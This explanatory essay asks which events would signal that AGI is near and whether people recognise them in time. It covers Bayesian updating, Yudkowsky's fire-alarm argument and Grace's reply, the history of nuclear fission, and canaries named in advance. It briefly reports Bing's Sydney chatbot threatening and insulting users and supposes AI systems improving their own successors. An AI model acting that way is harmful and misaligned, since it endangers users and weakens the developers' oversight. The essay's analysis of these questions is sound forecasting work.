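# Events that would signal AGI is near, and whether people recognise them in time

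## What makes an event good evidence that AGI is near

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and informed people disagree by decades about when anyone will succeed. A harbinger event is a demonstration or incident that gives strong evidence that AGI is near, whether or not the public recognises it. Harbingers matter because much of the work on making advanced AI safe and governing it depends on how much time is available. For example, a research programme that needs fifteen years to produce useful results is a poor choice if AGI is three years away.

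*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, lists dozens of developments that might precede AGI and matter for safety or policy. One is an event that gives strong grounds for thinking AGI is close, if not to everyone then at least to "a relevant minority". Kokotajlo thought such events could lead more people to take up safety and policy work, provided those people were well informed and good at forecasting, and could help those already in the field concentrate on the scenario that was actually coming. He called the list a speculative brainstorm and gave no evidence for either effect, so both have yet to be checked against real cases.

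### Terms that people run together

An event can be strong evidence that AGI is near even if few people see it. Suppose an AI system inside a laboratory redesigns the training method for its successor, and the successor improves more in a month than the staff had managed in a year. The few dozen employees who knew would have very strong evidence, but nobody outside the laboratory would be alarmed.

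In the AI safety literature, a fire alarm is an event that makes it common knowledge that acting on the danger is now socially acceptable, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that everyone else does. It need not be good evidence of the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people leave a building when the alarm rings, even though the alarm is a weaker sign of fire than smoke under a door.

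An event can also cause wide alarm without being much evidence that AGI is near. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close in ability to the best American ones, and American technology shares fell sharply. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) attribute the shock to analysts who had not realised how quickly AI capabilities spread between countries. The release was good evidence about competition but much weaker evidence about when AGI would arrive, since American companies had already reached roughly the same level.

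A warning shot is a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real. The EA Forum wiki entry *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of a worse one by raising concern, but notes that people also use it for any warning sign. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, produced threats and insults in some conversations, which some observers considered a warning shot. The essayist Gwern instead argued from the reaction that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug that engineers can easily patch. Sydney also shows why a warning shot differs from a harbinger of AGI, because a system can misbehave alarmingly while AGI is still far off. Kokotajlo accordingly gave a separate entry to a convincing failure of AI alignment (the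 effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

Researchers have published several lists of canaries, which are capabilities named in advance as signs that AGI is approaching. The term comes from the birds that miners carried to detect gas. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, by the economist Anton Korinek (2024), offers one candidate: AI systems that produce better AI systems with less and less human input, which it says would mark an important step towards AGI. Such a canary can fail as a warning because it arrives gradually. Korinek could already cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished coding tasks 56% faster, and no particular percentage marks the point at which the warning has come.

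The relevant minority are the few laboratory staff, officials, funders and leading researchers whose views affect what is done. Korinek compares recent warnings about AI with Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic weapons. Experts at the time were very unsure whether such weapons were realistic, and most of the public knew nothing about the matter, but the letter only had to persuade Roosevelt.

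### How far an event should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. Take a forecaster whose timeline, meaning her probability distribution over when AGI will arrive, puts 20% on the next three years. She is watching for a particular event, say an AI system that completes a month-long research project without help. She thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening this year if AGI is near (within the three years) and a 15% chance if it is not. Out of 100 equally likely futures, her beliefs come to this:

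| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within three years | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| AGI later or never | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

If the event happens, she is in one of the 24 futures in the first column. AGI is near in 12 of them, so her probability rises to 50%. In symbols:

P(near | event) = (0.60 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.50

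If the event doesn't happen, she is in one of the other 76, and AGI is near in 8 of those, so her probability falls to about 10.5%.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the event is if AGI is near than if it is not, which here is 0.60 / 0.15, or 4. It measures the strength of the evidence independently of anyone's starting estimate. A starting estimate of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 4 gives 1 to 1, which is 50% again. A colleague who started at 5% and accepted the same ratio would end at about 17%, and one who started at 60% would end at about 86%. All three would agree on how strong the evidence is but still disagree about how likely it is that AGI is near, so a small change in someone's forecast doesn't prove that they are being stubborn.

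Before the year begins, the forecaster can work out where she should expect to end up on average. She has a 24% chance of landing at 50% and a 76% chance of landing at about 10.5%. The first contributes 12 percentage points and the second 8, and the sum is the 20% she started with. This holds for any numbers, because

P(near) = P(near | event) × P(event) + P(near | no event) × P(no event)

Yudkowsky gives the derivation in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). The forecaster may know that her estimate will probably fall, since three times in four it drops by about nine and a half points. But the less likely rise of thirty points exactly balances those drops, so her expected change is zero. Anyone who expects their estimate to move in a known direction on average should already have changed it.

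Yudkowsky cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They took a woman's fear as proof of her guilt, and took her calm as proof too. A sceptic who reads every failure of an AI system as proof of its limits and every success as a trick is reasoning in the same way, as is an enthusiast who reads every success as proof of progress and explains away every failure.

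A more common and more respectable form of the mistake is to become much more worried about AI after seeing progress one already expected. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that when a model such as GPT-4 is released, people tend to try it, find it better than the last one, and become much more worried about AI. That makes sense if they had not expected so much progress so soon, but the release should have changed little for those who had. If a forecaster thinks a better chatbot next year is 95% likely if AGI is near and 90% likely if it is not, its arrival should raise her probability that AGI is near from, say, 20% to just under 21%.

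Real cases are more complicated than this arithmetic. The two likelihoods are judgements, and people rarely write them down beforehand. Events also come in clusters. Two independent events with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would raise the forecaster's probability from 20% to 80%, but if a single advance in training produced both, the second adds very little to the first. The ratio also depends on what "AGI" means, so a forecast that doesn't define it is close to meaningless. *AGI*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, gives the common definition as a system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* defines it as AI that can cost-effectively replace people at more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. A brilliant mathematical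 result is stronger evidence that the first kind of AGI is near than that the second is.

### Four properties that pull against each other

An event is good evidence that AGI is near if it has a high likelihood ratio, meaning that it is much more likely to happen if AGI is near than if it isn't. To be useful, the event must also leave enough time for a response, be visible to the people who must act, and be something they can verify quickly. Few events meet all of these conditions.

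Stronger evidence that AGI is near leaves less time to respond. The most convincing evidence would be a system just short of AGI, which would leave almost no time. Earlier signs leave more time, but they also fit more futures in which progress then stalls. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that incidents large enough that they ought to settle the matter could come too late for a response to help.

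Korinek recommends watching research breakthroughs, product releases, adoption across the economy, and financial markets. The first three appear roughly in that order, and more people can interpret the later ones. Korinek grants that the overall effect of many small research advances is hard to appreciate. Anyone can see adoption by looking over a younger colleague's shoulder, as he says he does, but by then the capability has existed for some time. Share prices reflect expectations about the future and are visible to everyone, but they are noisy and prone to booms, so a rise is weak evidence that AGI is near.

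Public attention is a poor guide to how informative an event is. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post, compares two cyberattacks that involved no capable AI agents. In 2015, attackers compromised three electricity distributors in Ukraine and cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours. This was the more technically sophisticated attack, but it left little impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company suspended operations, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House stepped in. The second attack drew more attention because it disrupted daily life.

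The fastest results to check are scores on tests with known answers, but developers can train towards such tests. This makes high scores more likely even if AGI is far away, so they are weaker evidence that it is near. Open-ended research by an AI system would be stronger evidence, but other scientists may need months to judge its quality. A company's announcement that it has built AGI is quick to read but is weak evidence without outside checks, since Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies have enormous incentives to declare some near-future system AGI. Harmful incidents are hard to attribute to AI. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, and investigators who found that a pathogen was engineered would then have to show that AI had contributed to it in a way that mattered.

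How much these conflicts matter depends on the response people want. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* favours a halt to work on more capable general systems, so it calls for an event sudden and visceral enough to turn the public against further AI development. It concludes that such an event may quite plausibly never come. Redirecting safety research is much easier, because perhaps only a few hundred people need to see the evidence and trust it, though a law or a treaty would still require the wider audience. Setting the standard for evidence too low is also risky. Kokotajlo warned that if attention to AGI rises and AGI does not soon arrive, a period of disillusionment may follow, and the public would then be more sceptical of the next sign.

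### Whether there is a threshold to give warning of

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the assumption behind all of this, that AGI's arrival would be an event worth anticipating. The atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion was unmistakable proof of success and had immediate effects. They argue that AGI will offer no such proof and that its effects will not be immediate. Economic effects depend on products, training, reorganised firms and new laws, and this process took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3% a year, and was extraordinary because that growth lasted. On the question of danger, they distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (what people allow it to do), and hold that people can keep withholding power however capable systems become.

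They add that nobody will be able to tell when AGI has been reached. A definition based on economic impact depends on what happens in the world, so a laboratory test can't show whether a system meets it. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to test, and those based on benchmarks reward doing well on the benchmark itself. When OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that he had now seen AGI, while others thought the improvement marginal. On this view, AGI can be identified only in hindsight, and a company's announcement that it has arrived gives businesses and governments no reason to act.

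Much of this criticism of the word "AGI" is persuasive. It does less damage to the idea that an event can signal AGI is near, because Bayes' rule needs only a proposition clear enough to assign a probability to. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly recommends that people who expect a sharp change name the specific milestone they think will trigger it, such as fully automated AI research and development (Toner, 2026). Forethought's *Broad Timelines* defends even the vague term. It grants that people may be unable to say in which year AI crossed their threshold, but argues that this does not make the term useless, just as hikers can talk sensibly about a mountain whose top is in the clouds.

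A gradual transition should also produce more signs than a sudden one. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems short of AGI should already be capable enough to cause a lot of change. Observers would have less warning of what Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* calls a silent intelligence explosion, in which AI has modest effects until one breakthrough sets off very rapid self-improvement. Forethought does not find the arguments for concentrating on that path compelling. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, observers will have years of evidence to work with. But each sign will be weak by itself, and people who get used to every step may never find a moment to stop and reconsider.

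Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems, and they want early-warning systems for it. This possibility is a large part of what people who look for signs of AGI care about. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would do little to delay a process that runs inside a few laboratories, and the safety work most sensitive to timing concerns those laboratories. The main disagreement is over how fast AI research can go once AI does most of it, and particular events can be evidence on that question.

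Three questions test whether an event served as a harbinger of AGI. First, did anybody name it in advance? A sign that people pick out afterwards may seem significant because of hindsight. Second, who changed their forecast, and by how much? A shift among the relevant minority can matter more than a month of news coverage. Third, what work changed as a result? Kokotajlo's entry left this question open in 2020.

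## The argument that no event will serve as a fire alarm

Some people in 2017 thought that AGI was too far away for safety research to be worthwhile, and proposed to begin once some event showed that it was near. Yudkowsky wrote his essay on fire alarms against this plan. If he is right, there may be many harbingers of AGI, but they will change little, because the people who notice them will go on waiting for one another. His argument has four steps:

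1. People who see an uncertain sign of danger often do nothing because they are afraid of looking foolish, and they mistake this fear for doubt about the danger.
2. A fire alarm removes the fear by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.
3. No result in AI short of AGI itself will do the same, because people will always be able to dispute what the result means.
4. People who wait for such a result before acting will therefore wait until it is too late to help much.

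He concludes that they should start now. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he says that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody would think it too early to plan. He adds that institutions that ignore a thirty-year warning are unlikely to respond competently to a five-year one. To test whether uncertainty about the date is what holds them back, he suggests that people imagine everyone on Earth shared their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, the uncertainty is not what stops them.

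Yudkowsky accepts that there may be evidence that AGI is near, and he changed some of his own views after AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat a leading Go player in 2016. But he argues that such evidence will never make it socially acceptable for people to act.

### Why people could dispute every sign

An impressive result can mean that AI has advanced, or that the task was easier than anyone thought. Some people once expected that a computer would need progress towards general intelligence to win the world chess championship. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with techniques that were of little use outside chess, so Yudkowsky thinks observers learned more about chess than about AGI. This will keep happening, because the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. He thought AlphaGo's methods were more general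 and so better evidence, but anyone could still reply that Go had turned out to be easy.

Leading researchers had also published criteria for believing that AGI was near. They would believe it when they could see how to build AGI with current tools, when their daily work stopped feeling difficult, or when a system seemed intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky replied that the first criterion would be met only at the very end, and that the second might never be met, since companies pay their best researchers to do whatever is still difficult. He assumed that a system meeting the third would already be AGI. He was wrong about this, because chatbots now seem intelligent to many people who do not regard them as AGI. The outcome still supports his larger argument, because experts had named this sign in advance and disagreed about what it meant when it appeared.

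He also doubted that confident claims about AGI being far away rested on any model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and the other named scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a program needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored between 50% and 60%, and within months a new paper reported about 70%.

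Survey forecasts were also inconsistent. In a 2017 survey of 352 researchers, one group gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, asked about every occupation, gave 121 years. Part of that gap may come from the questionnaire, since the second group had first given dates for several particular jobs and may have felt they had to give a later date for all occupations. The survey shows that the forecasts were unreliable, but not whether they were too early or too late.

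If experts are almost as likely to say AGI is "decades away" when it is near as when it is not, hearing them say so should barely change anyone's forecast.

### The smoke experiment

The psychological part of the argument rests on an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then blew what looked like smoke through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and others were in groups of three with no actors.

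According to *Bystander Apathy*, a post on LessWrong, 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% of those who sat with the actors did. Someone reported it in three of the eight groups of three real participants (38%). In the other five groups, nobody reported it even after it had filled the room, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico.

The figure for groups is worse than it looks, because any of the three members could have reported the smoke. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, we would expect a report from more than 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Of the 24 people in those eight groups, three reported it, and only one did so in the first four minutes.

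The reason they stayed is less clear. Participants who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it was not a fire but steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the others. Yudkowsky thinks people in this position mistake worry about what others will think for doubt about the fire. Latané and Darley leaned instead towards the explanation that the others' calm changed how each person interpreted the smoke. The distinction matters because embarrassed people need permission to act, while those who sincerely believe there is no fire need better evidence.

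Neither account covers everything Latané and Darley found. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists three causes of inaction in their research: fear of being judged, the influence of other people's reactions, and diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less need to act because others could. *Bystander Apathy* counts diffusion of responsibility as one of the two main causes, but Yudkowsky's essay leaves it out. This cause matters for AI because an official may be sure that AGI is near and unembarrassed to say so, yet still assume that preparing for it is another department's job. Assigning duties clearly might help with that, but a fire alarm would not.

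The experiment is also very different from the situation it is used to explain. The subjects were small groups of strangers who had a few minutes to react and no reason to talk to one another, whereas AI researchers have years to argue, publish and organise. The experiment makes it plausible that the presence of other people suppresses alarm, but it can't show how long the effect lasts.

### Grace's reply

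Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She accepted that people respond less to a risk when others are watching. But she rejected the idea that a fire alarm frees them to respond, and began her argument with alarms in real buildings.

People often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang as the smoke came in. The person who was alone got up to investigate, while the people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and moved quickly once a fire warden did. Grace also describes the 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Britain, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had hoped to finish their meals. She isn't sure that social reluctance explains those deaths. These examples show that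 an alarm does not reliably get a group to act, though they do not show how often people ignore alarms.

Grace thinks that when fire alarms work, they do so for several reasons. They wake people who are asleep, alert people in other rooms, and make an unbearable noise. They also give a nervous person something to point to besides her own judgement, and in schools and offices an authority backs them. Common knowledge may play a part, but most of the other effects come in degrees. One new piece of evidence, or one respected colleague who says she is worried, can make it a little easier for the next person to speak up.

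She also questions whether shame about fear explains the experiment. People find it hard to do almost anything conspicuous in company, even things that don't make them look frightened, such as wearing a cape, correcting a professor's equation, or leaving a room because banknotes seem to be falling outside the window. Another possible explanation is that walking out looks like asking the others to follow, which is painful if nobody does. Suppose someone could say, "I'm going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious." Saying this should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of fear, but easier if they dread not being followed, because it asks nothing of anyone else. Grace guesses that it would make leaving easier, but nobody has run the test.

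The groups may even have been behaving sensibly. Three people who all think that some smoke looks harmless have more evidence than one person does, and there was no fire. Grace thinks a bias against caution is likely overall, but weaker and messier than Yudkowsky suggests.

Her main objection is that societies often respond to a danger without any decisive signal. A few people become worried, investigate, and persuade others, who then find it less awkward to join them. She gives the example of the ozone layer. A few scientists were concerned first, then the American National Academy of Sciences published a report in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. With recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, a few biologists raised concerns about certain experiments. Their concerns led to the Asilomar conference of 1975 on how to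 do such work safely, although some scientists objected throughout.

These cases refute the claim that groups need a fire alarm before they can act, but they don't show that groups act in time. Chemists published the theory of ozone depletion in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the main treaty against it, in 1987. A thirteen-year delay was tolerable for a danger that grew slowly, but it would be far too long if AGI were three years away. Groups also sometimes fail to act on a warning at all. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could cause its seals to fail, and managers launched anyway.

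A weaker version of Yudkowsky's first premise therefore still holds. People do hold back in front of others, but for several reasons, and shame may not be the main one. His account of how fire alarms work looks mostly wrong. It is still plausible that no AI result will persuade everybody at once, though Grace says she is agnostic about this, and it matters less if concern can build gradually. She wants people to read the evidence as it arrives and correct for their bias towards calm, while he wants them to stop waiting for it. She also points out that people can build fire alarms. If a dean writes an evacuation rule months in advance, neither the dean nor the students who obey it look frightened when the siren goes off.

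### What physicists and officials did about fission

Yudkowsky uses historical examples to argue that even the people who will build a technology cannot foresee it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he built the first reactor. Nuclear fission is a good case for checking this claim because many of the people involved left dated letters and memoranda.

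The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. It required an element whose nuclei release more than one neutron for each neutron they absorb, so that each reaction can set off others. He did not know which element would do this, but he patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Several years of experiments failed to find such an element, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that the patent no longer seemed worth maintaining. In Berlin that same week, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing a paper reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting. Szilard heard the news in January 1939 and told the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

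Up to this point the history fits Yudkowsky's account well. The person who had thought longest about chain reactions had nearly given up in the week the crucial evidence appeared. But he recognised the evidence as soon as he saw it.

Fermi's 90% probably comes from a conversation Szilard recalled years later. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Ten per cent was not a foolish estimate, because nobody had yet measured whether fission released extra neutrons. In March 1939, experimenters in New York and Paris detected these neutrons, and on 17 March Fermi went to Washington to brief the US Navy. Szilard remembered that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard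 took it to mean assuming that the bomb would work and preparing for it. They disagreed about how to respond to a ten per cent chance at least as much as they disagreed about the physics.

Governments took much longer, as the dates show.

| Date | Event | Months after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find barium | 0 |
| January 1939 | Szilard sees that a bomb may be possible | 1 |
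| August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt, which Szilard had helped draft | 8 |
| October 1939 | Roosevelt receives the letter and sets up a committee | 10 |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Rudolf Peierls write their memorandum in Britain | 15 |
| July 1941 | A British committee reports that a bomb is feasible | 31 |
| August 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Project | 44 |
| December 1942 | Fermi's team achieves the first chain reaction | 48 |

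Einstein's letter persuaded Roosevelt to set up a committee, but it began with only $6,000 for materials. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum had more effect because it answered the main practical doubt. Most physicists believed that a bomb would need an impossibly large amount of uranium. Frisch and Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of the rare isotope uranium-235 might be enough. Their figure was far too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb. A British committee was meeting within weeks. It sent its findings to Washington in 1941, but the head of the American committee put them in his safe. His colleagues had not seen them when the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over that August to ask why nothing was happening.

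It took 43 months to get from Szilard's recognition to a large-scale project, longer than the 36 months from there to the bombing of Hiroshima. Some of the delay in starting was reasonable, since in 1939 nobody knew whether a usable bomb was possible and experiments needed time. Leaving the British report in a safe for months is harder to excuse.

The case of nuclear fission counts against the strong reading of Yudkowsky's history, that people cannot tell which signs matter. Physicists in Germany, France, Britain and the United States all saw within about four months that fission might lead to weapons or power. In April 1939 two German chemists wrote to their War Office about explosives. The public could read about the possibility too, as the *New York Times* ran a front-page story in May 1940 on uranium as a source of vast power. But the case supports Yudkowsky's claim that no event will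 serve as a fire alarm. Hiroshima astonished most people, and there was no point before it when everyone agreed that it was time to act. German officials had similar evidence and decided by 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war.

### Telling when AGI is one large project away

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through American and British journals for responses to his work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading fission physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. In September the government ordered uranium research to resume, though it is hard to say how much his letter contributed, because Soviet spies had already obtained British reports. His inference was correct, and it shows that the behaviour of experts can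 indicate how close a technology is.

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) propose a way to detect when AGI is "a Manhattan Project away". They use "runway" for a period in which researchers have solved the main theoretical problems, so that a huge engineering effort could finish the job in a few years. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, or roughly $80 billion a year for an economy the size of America's in 2020. Money alone does not create a runway. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to pay people to solve. By 1942 researchers could divide the project into parts, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and work on them at the same time.

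Levin and Maas suggest six signs that AGI research is approaching this stage:

- Researchers can list the sub-problems that would add up to AGI if they solved them all.
- They can estimate how much performance improves with more computing power, data or training time.
- Progress depends more on equipment, which money can buy, than on rare insights.
- There are several possible ways around each obstacle.
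- Experiments give results quickly.
- Well-informed organisations change their behaviour, for example when a laboratory suddenly seeks far more money or a government becomes secretive about AI.

The proposal is useful because most of these signs come in degrees and an outsider can check some of them. But it would fail completely if the last step were a single cheap discovery that unlocked the potential of existing systems, because there would be no runway to detect. Levin and Maas acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, since every comparable project they examined ended with large-scale engineering.

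In 2020 Levin and Maas judged that AGI research had probably not reached the runway. No leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan for building AGI, none had secured billions of dollars a year, and there were no credible rumours of a secret government project. Levin and Maas concede that all of these actors might be missing the signs, but they treat the apparent consensus as significant evidence. It is good evidence only to the extent that the actors reached their views independently, and each laboratory and government may instead be taking comfort from the calm of the others, as the students in the smoke did.

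The spending they proposed as a sign has since happened. They expected a project on the Manhattan scale to be too expensive for private companies, yet the largest technology companies now spend more than $80 billion a year of their own funds on data centres. This shows that well-informed companies believe more spending will bring progress. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the companies can also expect to earn money from systems that fall well short of it. A lack of published research is also a weaker sign than it was. Flerov could infer a weapons programme from missing papers because physicists normally published everything, but an AI company may withhold its methods just to stay ahead of competitors.

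Levin and Maas hoped that good measures of progress towards AGI could serve as a fire alarm and help governments take precautions. They also warned that a government that believes it could reach AGI quickly will suspect its rivals could too, and may start racing before it is sure. The history of nuclear fission supports their warning. Szilard and his colleagues pressed Roosevelt to act because they feared a German bomb, and the United States responded by building its own.

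### The alarms that history forgets

People remember Szilard because the bomb worked. If uranium had released too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, his patent would have been worthless and nobody would cite him in discussions of AI. Yudkowsky's examples have a similar problem, since people repeat the pessimistic predictions of Wright and Fermi because they turned out to be so wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledges that many people who said something was fifty years away were right.

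How seriously to take an alarmed minority of experts depends on how often such minorities form when a technology is not near. Suppose one forms 80% of the time when a technology is near. If one also forms 10% of the time when it is not, the alarm has a likelihood ratio of 8 and should raise a 20% probability that the technology is near to about 67%. If one forms 50% of the time when it is not, the ratio is only 1.6 and the probability should rise to about 29%. Fission is a single case of an alarmed minority forming when a technology was near, and it provides no evidence about how often they form when one is not.

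AI has also had false alarms. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. From 1983 to 1993 DARPA, the American military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on a programme that Levin and Maas describe as pursuing what people would now call AGI. They think the agency wrongly believed AGI was within reach. Even Szilard's group was only partly right, since the German bomb project they feared never came close to succeeding.

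Such warnings could be useful even if most of them were wrong. Levin and Maas note that if nine out of ten attempts to sprint to AGI are premature and one succeeds, the possibility still deserved attention, and Rabi had made much the same point about a ten per cent chance. But a reason to take precautions against an unlikely event is not evidence that the event is likely. Laboratory staff who expressed alarm in public in 2026 may know of unpublished results, which gives their warnings more weight than an outsider's. How much more depends on how often people in their position have been alarmed for nothing, and nobody has kept a record of that. Forecasts and warning signs that people wrote down before they knew the outcome are a better guide than famous stories, because they include the misses as well as the hits.

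## Warning signs that researchers named in advance

In 2020 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked what would alert people that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, was close. He answered in *MIT Technology Review* with four canaries:

- AI systems formulate their own learning problems. A learner driver decides to take lessons, notices that her parallel parking is poor, and practises it. Etzioni thought machines did only the last part of learning, the statistics.
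- Cars drive themselves as well as people drive them.
- AI doctors interview patients, weigh complications, consult colleagues, and cope with cases nobody planned for.
- An AI system holds a substantive conversation on a rich topic. When Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his bag because it was too large, and asked what to do, Alexa had no answer.

He left out victories at games because he credited AlphaGo's win to the people who had framed the problem. He also left out the full Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, because he thought a machine that passed would already have reached human level.

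Six years later, the warning sign about conversation has appeared. Chatbots discuss rich topics at length and easily answer the trophy question. It is less clear whether the other signs have appeared. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but nobody has agreed on what would count as human-level driving. People ask chatbots about their symptoms, but human doctors still do the whole job Etzioni described. AI agents now run experiments on other AI models, mostly to answer questions that people have set.

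Etzioni did not say what to conclude from the collapse of one canary out of four, but he did say that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. A reply on LessWrong, *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, agreed that most of his canaries were good signs, and for that reason disputed that there would be ample time. If a working AI doctor means that human-level AI is not far off, preparation that takes years has to begin before there is one. The reply compared his plan to funding disease control only after a local outbreak has begun to spread. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, an EA Forum post, was more favourable to him. It argued that by the time self-driving cars and AI doctors are in use, their makers will have had to solve limited versions of the safety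 problem. Those solutions may or may not work for AGI.

### Capabilities that unlock others

Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition, but *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone 2024, first appeared in 2021) proposes a procedure for finding them. Organisers first ask experts what current systems cannot do, and treat overcoming each limitation as a milestone. Neither machine learning researchers nor psychologists have special knowledge of when AGI will arrive, so the organisers ask the researchers about the methods they use every day and the psychologists about the human abilities that machines lack. The experts then draw a graph of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that leads to an important later milestone.

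To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews in which 25 experts from several disciplines had described what was holding machine learning back from the level of an average adult on economically relevant tasks. Their graph produced three candidates:

- representations that break an input into separate parts, which the system can then recombine
- flexible memory, which a system can update and reuse as it learns
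- the ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention

They drew the arrows themselves, without a panel of experts, and describe the result as far from definitive.

These canaries are hard to check in 2026 because they are internal abilities and the chapter gives no test for them. In the graph, grammar and mathematical reasoning depend on representations with separable parts. Language models now write grammatical prose and solve hard mathematical problems. Perhaps they acquired such representations in training and nobody noticed the warning sign, or perhaps the graph was wrong about that dependence. Etzioni's canaries are easier to observe, but he gave little argument that they had to come before AGI.

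Cremer and Whittlestone also warn that a canary capability might unlock the remaining capabilities so quickly that people would have no time to respond, and that a good map of the route to advanced AI could help people build it sooner. They would still rather watch some false canaries than miss a real one, and they say that only a trial that tracks predictions over years could show how accurate the method is.

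### What 25 researchers said would change their minds

The most detailed record of signs named in advance is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI that does AI research. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI) and four had left one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. They were among 182 people invited, who were found through published papers, conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. People who agree to an interview on this subject probably take it more seriously than those who don't reply, so the sample is weak evidence of how common a view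 is among AI researchers, but better evidence of the reasons they give for it.

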